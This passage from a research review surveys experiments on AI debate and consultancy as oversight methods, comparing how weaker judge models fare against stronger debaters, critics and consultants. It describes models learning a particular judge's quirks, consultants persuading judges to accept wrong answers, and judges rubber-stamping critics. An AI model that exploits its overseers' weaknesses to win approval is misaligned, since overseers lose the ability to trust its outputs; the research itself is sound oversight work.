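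Either the debaters were not refuting each other properly or the judge was not using the refutations. A transcript in the paper suggests at least the first. In it, two copies of the fully trained model argue about whether a family in a story is travelling together as missionaries or to make money. One quotes a woman called Reba on building up a community and having many children, and the other quotes Grampa boasting about a hundred million dollars. In the second round, each says, in nearly the same words, that the other has misinterpreted its quotation. The debater arguing for money then offers Grampa's complaint about the quality of "these '23 models" as proof of a bad investment. The exchange has the form of a rebuttal, but a judge who cannot see the story cannot tell whose reading is right. In Khan and colleagues' debate about Teena, by contrast, a debater showed that a quotation came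 from the wrong scene.

If refutation was missing because the debaters were weak, better debaters should make the second round matter. Later evidence doesn't support this so far. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used much stronger models on problems the judge could see in full, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge. The study did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

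*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accurately reports that Arnesen and colleagues found self-play training improved judge accuracy. However, the improvement did not come from judges seeing errors exposed in the debate.

### More evidence, and a judge they had not trained against

The speeches changed in a way that fits this explanation. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation model. The consultant quoted 70% less, though its figures varied so much that the decline was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

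Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims work less well when there is an opponent, because they look bad beside well-evidenced ones. A lone consultant can repeat itself without facing that comparison. Khan and colleagues had also found that better quotations were associated with better verdicts, but they got better quotations by selecting arguments or using better models. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, a small model learned to quote more because it won more often that way.

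A model trained against one judge can also learn that judge's quirks. To check for this, the researchers had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Across the stages of training, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters seem to have learned to persuade language models more generally, while the consultants seem to have learned what works on the judge they trained against.

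Some of that contrast may arise because the consultants' win rates covered a narrower range (36% to about 50%) than the debaters' (31% to 67%), and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same developer and may share weaknesses. No people judged these debates.

The experiment also did not test whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the debaters always defended the answers they were given. Michael, a co-author, made this point in *Empirical Progress on Debate* a few weeks after the paper appeared. He said that supervisors had become more accurate, but that the goal is to train more accurate models, and it is not clear how a judge choosing between two wrong answers would push a model in the right direction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to that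 goal by using reinforcement learning on a model that writes its own solutions to maths problems.

### Two training studies compared

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan attributed his flat trend to the models' limited capability. That explanation is hard to accept in its simple form, because Llama, a smaller model, produced the trend that Claude 2 had not. This suggests a problem with the earlier set-up, although the two studies differ in almost every respect.

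| | Radhakrishnan | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Claude 2 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
| Practice before self-play | none on debate speeches reported | 2,574 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo |
| Training method | PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | modified DPO |
| What earned a reward | beating the argument for the other answer | beating another speech for the same answer |
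| Speeches per side | one | two, or one in the shorter version |
| Judge | Claude 2, trained alongside on correct answers | GPT-4-Turbo, trained beforehand on human verdicts |
| Quotation during training | roughly constant | nearly doubled |
| Test questions | 500 | 433 |
| Accuracy as debaters improved | no strong effect | up four points |

The lack of replies now looks like a poor explanation for Radhakrishnan's flat trend, because accuracy also rose with Llama when each side gave a single speech. The amount debaters quoted looks like a better explanation. If trained debaters help a judge mainly by showing it more of the story, debaters who learn to win without quoting more might not help it at all. The Claude 2 debaters had no limit on how much they could quote, but the amount they quoted hardly changed.

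The rewards may have mattered too. Under Radhakrishnan's scheme, a good argument for a hopeless answer would usually lose, so training would discourage such arguments unless the algorithm allowed for the weakness of the answer. Comparing two speeches for the same answer avoids this problem.

A defender of debate can also attribute much of the difference to skill. Before self-play began, Llama was trained to imitate thousands of speeches by stronger debaters, so it was a better debater than its size implies. Claude 2 may have debated poorly because it lacked this training. This version of the "too weak" defence is still tenable, but it attributes the weakness to training rather than to the model itself, so it gives no reason to wait for more capable models.

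The judge is an equally plausible cause. Radhakrishnan's judge was a version of Claude 2. Valentine had found that Claude 2 models gained much less from debate than GPT-4-Turbo did, and training on correct answers may not have closed that gap.

The two studies may not disagree. With 500 questions, the difference between two accuracies near 75% has a margin of error of about five points, so Radhakrishnan could easily have missed a four-point rise in 2023. Claude 2's debaters also improved less, by about 100 Elo points, while Llama's 82.5% win rate against its former self corresponds to about 270. If accuracy had risen by the same amount per Elo point in both studies, Radhakrishnan should have seen a gain of about 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because Elo ratings depend on the judge. Arnesen and colleagues also decided each match on the judge's average confidence after the debaters had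 swapped sides, which probably makes the stronger debater win more often.

Separating these explanations would require experiments that change one row of the table at a time, for example by training Llama with Radhakrishnan's rewards while keeping the same GPT-4-Turbo judge.

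## Results when the judge sees the same information as the debaters

Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. tested debaters on stories that the judge could not read. In both studies, the debaters who helped the judge most were those who quoted more of the story or chose better passages. These quotes help a judge who lacks evidence, but people supervising a model that reasons better than they do may already have all the evidence. They could still fail to judge the answer, just as someone can read every line of a long proof without knowing whether it is correct.

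### Why hidden text is a special case

When the text is hidden from the judge, the judge may be as capable as the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and it judged much better when it could read the story itself. The debate gave the judge some of the information that the experimenters had withheld.

When a judge lacks information the debaters have, the obvious remedy is to show it the text. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that every judge they tried did best when it read the article directly, including one too weak to benefit from debate. Showing the text doesn't solve the problem when the judge can't follow the reasoning.

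A program can check quotations from a hidden text, but it can't check a step in an argument about chemistry or law in the same way. Kenton and colleagues doubted that people overseeing much stronger systems would have such a tool, so they wanted the gap between debater and judge to come from ability as well as missing information.

### Nine tasks and four judges

They turned nine existing tests into questions with two possible answers and used 128 questions from each.

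| Test | Questions | What the judge could not see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA, extractive version | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | The same kind of question, with no explanation for anyone | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams in many subjects | Nothing |
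| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles about invented facts | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Which of two short programs solves a school maths problem | Nothing |
| MMMU | College questions that include images | Nothing |

Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, wrote the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5, the older Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. Debates lasted three rounds, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked each argument from four candidates. In consultancy, the judge could question the consultant.

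### Debate against the judge alone

Debate beat consultancy on the hidden-text tasks, except possibly with Gemma 7B, and on the five text tasks with nothing hidden. The results on the image questions are less clear. Kenton and colleagues say in their main text that consultancy did significantly worse there, but they exclude the image task from the clear differences between debate and consultancy listed in an appendix.

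The comparison with a judge answering alone was much less favourable to debate.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better than the judge alone | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

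Kenton and colleagues give their accuracies only in plots, but the p-values allow a rough estimate of the differences. The five text tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge contain 640 questions. If a judge's verdicts with and without a debate differed on a quarter of these, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's gain would then be about four points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to eight. The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 would be about three points, and its interval would include zero.

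Even the evidence for GPT-3.5's gain is weak. If debate made no difference for any of the four judges, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that at least one comparison fell below p = 0.05. On the image questions, debate also did not differ significantly from the judge alone (p = 0.11), and 128 questions are too few to rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results for two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and concluded that debate had a small benefit or none for these judges. They gave less weight to Gemma 7B, which was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing that the judge did not.

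Changing the set-up hardly mattered. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting the second debater see the first one's argument before replying. Judges did not improve after seeing six worked examples. Asking them to reason step by step before giving a verdict made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the better reasoning in the transcript.

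Using one version of each argument instead of the best of four did not substantially reduce accuracy, although selecting the best version seemed to make the debaters more persuasive. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because selecting the best version is a stand-in for training.

### The judge missed flaws that the debater had found

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from the logic puzzles and 12 from TruthfulQA. Each puzzle gives a set of facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and the question is whether a conclusion follows from them. The judge must choose between a correct chain of reasoning and one with some statements reversed.

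In 11 of the 12 puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own. The debater with the right answer had often pointed out exactly where the other side went wrong, but the judge failed to use this. Only one of the mistakes came from a poor argument by the debater with the right answer.

The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. Half came from ambiguous questions, where the debater with the wrong answer interpreted the question in a way that favoured it. In two others, the debater with the right answer argued badly. In two more, the judge was inattentive and let the debater with the wrong answer steer it towards part of the question. One error was a logical mistake by the judge, and one question needed outside information.

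Weak debating therefore explains about three of the 24 mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, human judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The two analyses counted causes differently, and 24 debates from two tasks are a small sample, but they suggest that weak debating explains the hidden-text errors much better than the logic errors. A more skilful debater might have made the flaw harder to miss in the logic debates, but the judge there was the same model as the debaters and had already failed to act on a correct explanation.

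### A consultant who must defend a falsehood

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, though people wouldn't use an AI adviser this way in practice. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that this requirement makes consultancy an artificially weak baseline, and that researchers should check whether debate beats a consultant that chooses its own side.

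Roger let an untrustworthy model choose the answer and relied on training to keep it honest. The model picks an answer and justifies it, and is rewarded for how convincing the judge finds the justification. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, a model that maximizes this reward will learn to pick true answers. After training, the model's choice is the final answer, and no judge is needed.

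Roger used a toy example to show that training a single model to maximise its average score from the judge could beat debate. Suppose, with invented figures, that arguments for the right answer score 62 out of 100 on average and arguments for the wrong answer score 60, with random variation in each score that has a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge who compares one argument from each side will choose correctly only about 53% of the time, but the single model will do best by defending the right answer every time. Roger described his assumptions as somewhat unrealistic, because they require that the model cannot predict the random variation and that seeing two arguments side by side does not change how the judge scores them.

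By the same reasoning, if the wrong answer scored 62 and the right one 60, the model would learn to give the wrong answer every time. Roger accepted this, but said that anyone who knew the judge was so easily misled should not be consulting AIs on that question.

One commenter argued that how convincing an argument is depends on the format. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either one alone but would have to compare them after hearing both.

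Another commenter, who had used the even split in his own experiments, defended it as a measure of what a judge learns from each format. A judge who defers to a model that is usually right already scores high, which hides differences between methods. He thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger agreed that assigned consultancy was useful for debugging a debate protocol, but not for deciding how best to use an untrusted expert.

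Roger gave open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA. Both forecasts are for a consultant trained with reinforcement learning, so experiments that only prompt a model cannot settle them.

### When the AI chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate without this training. They did this by sorting their existing transcripts by the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. In open debate, they call the debater who defends that answer the protagonist.

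Judges followed an open consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debates, they were much better at noticing when the protagonist was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right.

Because the model is usually right, each point of accuracy that debate loses on the questions the model gets right must be offset by a larger gain on the questions it gets wrong. On the text questions with nothing hidden, where the model was right 84% of the time, the gain must be more than five points. On the hidden-text tasks, where it was right 88% of the time, the gain must be more than seven points. On the image questions, where it was right 71% of the time, two and a half points are enough.

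Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared or reversed once the consultant could choose its answer. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

Open consultancy is still not a good way to supervise a model, because a developer who trained the model on its verdicts would reward most of the model's mistakes. Open debate would reward fewer of them. Kenton and colleagues considered this the more important comparison, since the purpose of oversight is to catch a stronger model's errors.

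The first results from Kenton and colleagues understated judges' accuracy in consultancy. Roger pointed out online that some weak judges were scoring lower than they would have by simply trusting the consultant. This led the researchers to find a bug in their code, which had used the weak judge's own answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant preferred. The main change in the corrected graphs was higher accuracy in open consultancy, with weak judges scoring about as well as the consultant did when answering alone.

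### Stronger debaters, smaller gains

Kenton and colleagues tested whether better debaters help by comparing Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. Each wrote a single opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged.

On the hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts, as in Khan and colleagues' study, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters had similar ratings and the judge's accuracy varied little between them. Kenton and colleagues saw the overall effect as weakly positive for debate and suggested that Khan and colleagues' finding might not extend reliably beyond QuALITY.

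They suspected that the judge depends more on the debaters when it cannot see the source. That would also explain why the ratings barely differed. Suppose a judge who can see the source picks the right answer 85% of the time, whoever is arguing. Each debater defends the right answer in half its debates, so it would win 85% of those and 15% of the rest, or 50% overall. Strong and weak debaters would then have the same rating.

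The flat result on these tasks is therefore weak evidence against the defence. It resembles the case in which the new debaters barely beat the old ones and nothing changes, which does not test the defence. The main judge was also at least as capable as every debater, so stronger debaters could tell it little that it could not work out for itself. Gemini Pro 1.0, a judge weaker than the best debaters, gave somewhat similar results, although it rated Gemma 7B more highly.

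### Seven debaters on school mathematics

A smaller replication in 2024 used only school maths problems. The researchers generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs and paired them with the right ones. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated by writing one argument each, and four models judged. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debate did not consistently beat the judge alone. Accuracy did not rise with the debaters' persuasiveness.

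This is weak evidence against the defence. Some of the debaters were far more capable than some of the judges, but the persuasiveness ratings did not track capability. As a judge, GPT-4o rated GPT-3.5 the most persuasive of the seven models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth and itself fifth. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. Judges also tended to favour models from their own family. Ratings like these mostly measure what a particular judge likes, so a flat line plotted against them does not show what better reasoning would do.

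Some of the strongest models may have lost because they would not defend incorrect mathematical arguments. In a separate small experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro debated exam questions in the role of subject experts, and both sometimes abandoned their assigned answers on algebra, mathematics and physics questions. Claude once added a note to the human evaluator explaining that, as a mathematician, it had to admit when an argument was wrong. Conceding lowers a model's win rate but gives the judge the right answer.

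The sample was also small. With 100 questions, the standard error of a judge's accuracy is four or five percentage points, so a modest upward trend would be easy to miss.

### Training the judge instead of the debaters

Kenton and colleagues also suggested that their results were mixed because weighing two opposed arguments may be an unfamiliar task for chatbots, which developers train and select largely on answering questions directly. They suggested that a little training in judging might be enough for debate to beat direct answering.

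George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller tried this later in 2024, in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues had mostly picked the wrong answer at random, which makes questions easier, so debate can help less.

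The debates had three turns. The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 transcripts labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, as Radhakrishnan had done. They tested the judges on 1,000 other questions.

| Judge, after training | No debate | Debaters are the same model as the judge | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best-of-4 |
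|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | same as previous column | not reported |

With the best debaters, GPT-3.5 gained 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, gained 6.75 points, with an interval of about 3 to 10.5. Without best-of-4, GPT-3.5 gained 4.0 points, with an interval starting at about zero. GPT-4o's gain was not significant when it judged debates between its own copies.

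GPT-3.5 is well below Valentine's minimum for a useful judge, yet training on 500 examples made debate useful to it. Before this training, GPT-3.5 did worse after debates than the blind judge, no matter how strong the debaters were.

GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings, both before and after it was trained. Before training, though, it was less accurate than the blind judge even with the best debaters.

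A commenter wondered whether weaker debaters led the trained judge to worse verdicts only because their style was unfamiliar, since the judge had learned from debates between GPT-4o debaters using best-of-4. George replied that the debaters' ratings were about the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge on each debater's transcripts would give roughly the same graph. Best-of-4 did not significantly raise the debaters' ratings, so the evidence that stronger debaters lead to better verdicts comes mostly from differences between models.

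Debate did not help when George and colleagues trained judges on a mixture of debates, with debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. They presumed that the judges had learned to ignore the arguments. This result is less encouraging for debate as a training method, because debaters in self-play pass through a similar range of skill as they improve, and a judge trained alongside them could also learn to ignore their arguments.

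### Does the gain carry over?

The "too weak" defence requires stronger debaters to produce gains on the kind of task that gave the null result. They do when the text is hidden from the judge, and Kenton and colleagues extended Khan and colleagues' trend to other reading tasks of this kind. When the judge can see the whole problem, the best evidence from 2024 is the GPT-3.5 row in the table. Debaters no better than the judge added half a point, while GPT-4o debaters added four to six. The defence predicts this difference if weakness means not knowing enough.

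The row for GPT-4o mini fits this pattern less well. Debaters of its own level added 4.65 points, and switching to GPT-4o debaters added only 1.6 more, which is within the margin of error. Comparisons along each row are also imperfect because George and colleagues apparently trained a separate judge for each kind of debate.

Their prompted GPT-4o debaters did not help the GPT-3.5 judge before it was trained, but the same debaters helped it afterwards, so the judge was the weak part on these questions. A defender of debate can still blame the earlier failure on a lack of skill, but the skill was missing in the judge, and better debaters would not have fixed that.

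George and colleagues also reported no consultancy condition. The blind judge saw only the question and two answers, while the debate judge also read several paragraphs of GPT-4o's reasoning. A single explanation from GPT-4o might have helped the judge as much as the debate did. On MMLU-Pro, a judge that adopted GPT-4o's answers would have scored about 80%. GPT-4o mini scored about the same after reading the best debates, and GPT-3.5 scored almost five points lower. Elasky and colleagues, using newer models on coding problems in 2026, found that debate's lead over consultancy shrank when they used a larger judge.

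## How much better the critic must be than the judge

George and colleagues found that trained GPT-3.5 judges gained from debates between more capable models, but hardly at all from debates between copies of GPT-3.5. Perhaps the benefit of debate depends on how strong the debaters are relative to the judge. Elasky and colleagues made this idea measurable by scoring how well the critic and the judge each tell right answers from wrong ones. They found that debate helped only when the critic was clearly better at this than the judge.

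### The protocol

One model plays both debaters. As proposer it solves a problem, and as critic it reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the problem and the solution throughout. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution.

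The critic does not have to oppose the proposer. In the online discussion of the work, a researcher from earlier debate experiments said the format sounded like a "scaffolded grader" and was not adversarial debate, and the team agreed that it was not adversarial. The results are therefore evidence about whether a capable critic helps a judge, but much weaker evidence about whether a judge can withstand a skilled opponent arguing for a falsehood.

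The coding questions were 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The logic questions were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In the table, the numbers after the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Pairing | Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Debate's lead over consultancy (95% interval) |
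|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Small Qwen | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |

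The two null results are fairly precise. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have detected a lead of more than three to five points.

### Why accuracy would mislead

The points in the table are hundredths of macro-F1, not percentage points of accuracy. A judge that accepted every solution from the large Qwen proposer would be about 74% accurate but would catch no errors.

Macro-F1 gives such a judge much less credit. For right solutions, the F1 score is

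F1 = 2 × (right solutions accepted) / (2 × right solutions accepted + all wrong verdicts)

The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, but counts wrong solutions rejected instead of right solutions accepted. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so rejecting wrong solutions counts as much as accepting right ones, however rare the wrong ones are. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.85 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.42.

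The researcher who objected to the format also pointed out that macro-F1 is biased: between two judges who guess at random, it favours the one that accepts and rejects more evenly. Consultancy makes judges agree more, so the measure could favour debate. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the large Qwen pairing, random judges that accepted solutions as often as the real ones did would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. This bias therefore explains about one of the 14 points.

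Debate's lead in plain accuracy was 7.6 points for large Qwen and about 11 points for both Gemini and Opus. Those gains are still significant, but smaller than the gains in macro-F1.

### One pairing in detail

The figures below are the large Qwen results scaled to 1,000 solutions, of which about 737 were right and 263 wrong. The critic's macro-F1 comes from applying the formula to its error rates.

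| Whose verdict | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, seeing only the solution | 690 | 170 | 0.66 |
| Judge, after consultancy | 702 | 160 | 0.69 |
| Judge, after debate | 703 | 87 | 0.83 |
| Critic | 702 | 72 | 0.86 |

Debate's lead over consultancy comes almost entirely from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, 33% after debate compared with about 61% after consultancy. The judge accepted right solutions at nearly the same rate after both. Gemini and Opus judges also accepted fewer wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy. For a developer who wants to train a model on the verdicts, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than accepting more right ones.

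In one coding problem, the program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When the judge saw the solution alone, it reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct lower bound. The judge worked out the bound itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

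A longer case for the proposer did not have the same effect. On the coding problems, the researchers also tried two consultants, each defending its own solution. This raised the judge's macro-F1 by a non-significant 2.1 points for large Qwen and lowered it by 5.6 points for small Qwen.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check rather than merely repeating them.

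The critics that helped their judges differed from those that didn't in how far they outperformed their own judge. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two that did not help, so that advantage does not explain the difference. The critics' scores here are again calculated from their error rates.

| Pairing | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, seeing only the solution | Critic's lead | Change in the judge's score after reading the critic's opening |
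|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen | 0.86 | 0.66 | about +19 points | +18.5 points |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.72 | about +18 points | +17.7 points |
| Opus | 0.74 | 0.62 | about +12 points | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss | 0.73 | 0.79 | about −6 points | −1.6 points |
| Small Qwen | 0.74 | 0.73 | about +1 point | +2.3 points |

The gpt-oss critic misjudged 20.3% of the solutions, while the judge it was advising misjudged 16.7% on its own. The critic could therefore add little to the judge's own assessment, which is enough to explain the null result.

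To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers had Claude Opus label samples of correct verdicts by whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Large Qwen, Gemini and Opus judges had done so in 88% to 100% of cases, after either consultancy or debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the rate for small Qwen fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels.

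In one gpt-oss debate, the judge failed to check what the proposer's program actually did. The program gave the wrong output when the input was 0, and the critic identified that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote out a table of checks that relied on a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate. This would define "strong enough" without reference to whether debate succeeded. But the people who most need debate cannot tell which answers are right, so they would have to assume that the critic's lead on questions they can grade carries over to questions they can't.

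### Did the judges check the critic or copy it?

In the table above, wherever the critic had a lead over the judge, the judge improved by almost the same amount. This would happen if the judge simply adopted the critic's verdict. In that case, the lead and the gain are largely the same quantity, so the lead does little to explain the gain.

Changing the judge gives the same impression. The researchers showed the large Qwen transcripts to a bigger judge, the same size as the debaters, and also tried both judges with simpler instructions.

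| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The bigger judge scored much higher than the smaller one after consultancy but no higher after debate. If judges were checking the critic, a more capable judge should have caught more of its mistakes, but the score after debate stayed just below the critic's own 0.86. The bigger judge is the same model as the critic, though, so it may miss the same mistakes.

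Judges were originally instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code themselves. This sometimes backfired with the smaller Qwen judge. In one case the proposer and critic both correctly called a program sound, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code prevents. Simpler instructions raised this judge's score after consultancy by eight points, which halved debate's lead to 7.3 points, the figure Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

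In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote their forum post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and the new version is more sceptical about the judges. They report that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it should catch that it does catch, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". Recall also fell for the gpt-oss and small Qwen judges, by 0.34 and 0.25. Some of the drop must come from difficulty, because questions that fool a critic tend to be hard for anyone.

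The judges did not blindly copy the critic's verdicts. If the gpt-oss judge had, its score would have fallen by about six points after it read the critic, but it fell by only 1.6. Still, the more a judge relies on the critic's verdict, the less debate differs from asking the stronger model to mark its own work. That may be acceptable when the critic is honest. These prompted critics generally were, but nobody had trained them to win.

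Rebuttals did not help the judges check anything either. The large Qwen, Gemini and Opus judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. Rebuttals changed more of the small Qwen judge's verdicts, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but its score did not improve.

### What five pairings can show

Debate helped in the pairings with the most capable debaters, as the "too weak" defence implies. These results were also from 2026 and on problems the judge could see in full. On such problems, Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debaters had given judges a small benefit or none.

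However, five pairings are too few to separate the effect of general capability from that of the critic's lead over the judge. If three of the five gain, a ranking unrelated to the gains has a one in ten chance of putting those three on top. The three that gained come out on top whether the pairings are ranked by debater capability, by the critic's lead, or by how badly the judge did when it saw only the solution. On that last measure, the judges that gained scored 0.62 to 0.72, and the others scored 0.73 and 0.79. The Opus critic was hardly better than the gpt-oss and small Qwen critics by this measure, but its judge had more room to improve. Scores on logic and code are not strictly comparable, and the task may matter as well, since both logic pairings gained but only one of the three coding pairings did.

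Elasky and colleagues never changed the debaters while keeping the same judge, so they did not test the defence's central premise. Their controlled comparison changed the judge, and it shows that a better judge can remove most of debate's lead. Another study could find a similar lead because its researchers chose a weak judge or instructed it poorly, without any improvement in the debaters.

### A minimum ability for the judge

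The rewritten post also explains the results differently from the paper. It says that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold, and that weaker judges summarize the critic's arguments without checking them. On the paper's view, a judge can also be too strong for debate, because a judge as good as the critic has nothing to gain. Both explanations could be right if debate helps only judges between these two limits.

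The threshold is hard to determine. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the coding problems and gained nothing, while the Gemini judge solved 13% of the logic puzzles and gained 14 points. Solving ability is a poor guide to checking ability, since checking a grid against worked examples may be much easier than finding the rule. Elasky and colleagues say the threshold also depends on the subject.

The post adds results on olympiad-style mathematics. In the earlier version, the team called problems graded only on the final answer a poor test, because models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A flaw in the reasoning therefore did not show that the answer was wrong.

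| Pairing, on mathematics | Judge, seeing only the solution | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Small Qwen | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

With these included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings by Elasky and colleagues' count. The new wins are large Qwen and gpt-oss on mathematics. But consultancy made all three judges worse, apparently because the consultant persuaded them to accept wrong answers. Compared with judging from the solution alone, debate helped large Qwen by about five points, made almost no difference for gpt-oss and hurt small Qwen by five points.

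The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence that the judge had crossed a threshold in mathematics. The judge did better after debate than after consultancy, but it would have done just as well without any arguments. For large Qwen, debate's lead in mathematics was also only 2.5 points in accuracy, compared with 15.5 points in macro-F1.

### When the stronger model pulls further ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give reasons to doubt that a larger gap between critic and judge is better. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model trying to defeat it, and rated models in both roles in four games, including debate. They measured general capability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

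In their debate game, each judge model judged debates by each debater model on 20 questions from each of four datasets that Kenton and colleagues had also used. The judge won if it chose the right answer. On three of the datasets, including QuALITY, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters got about the same ratings as less capable ones. On BoolQ, ratings changed little with capability for either judges or debaters.

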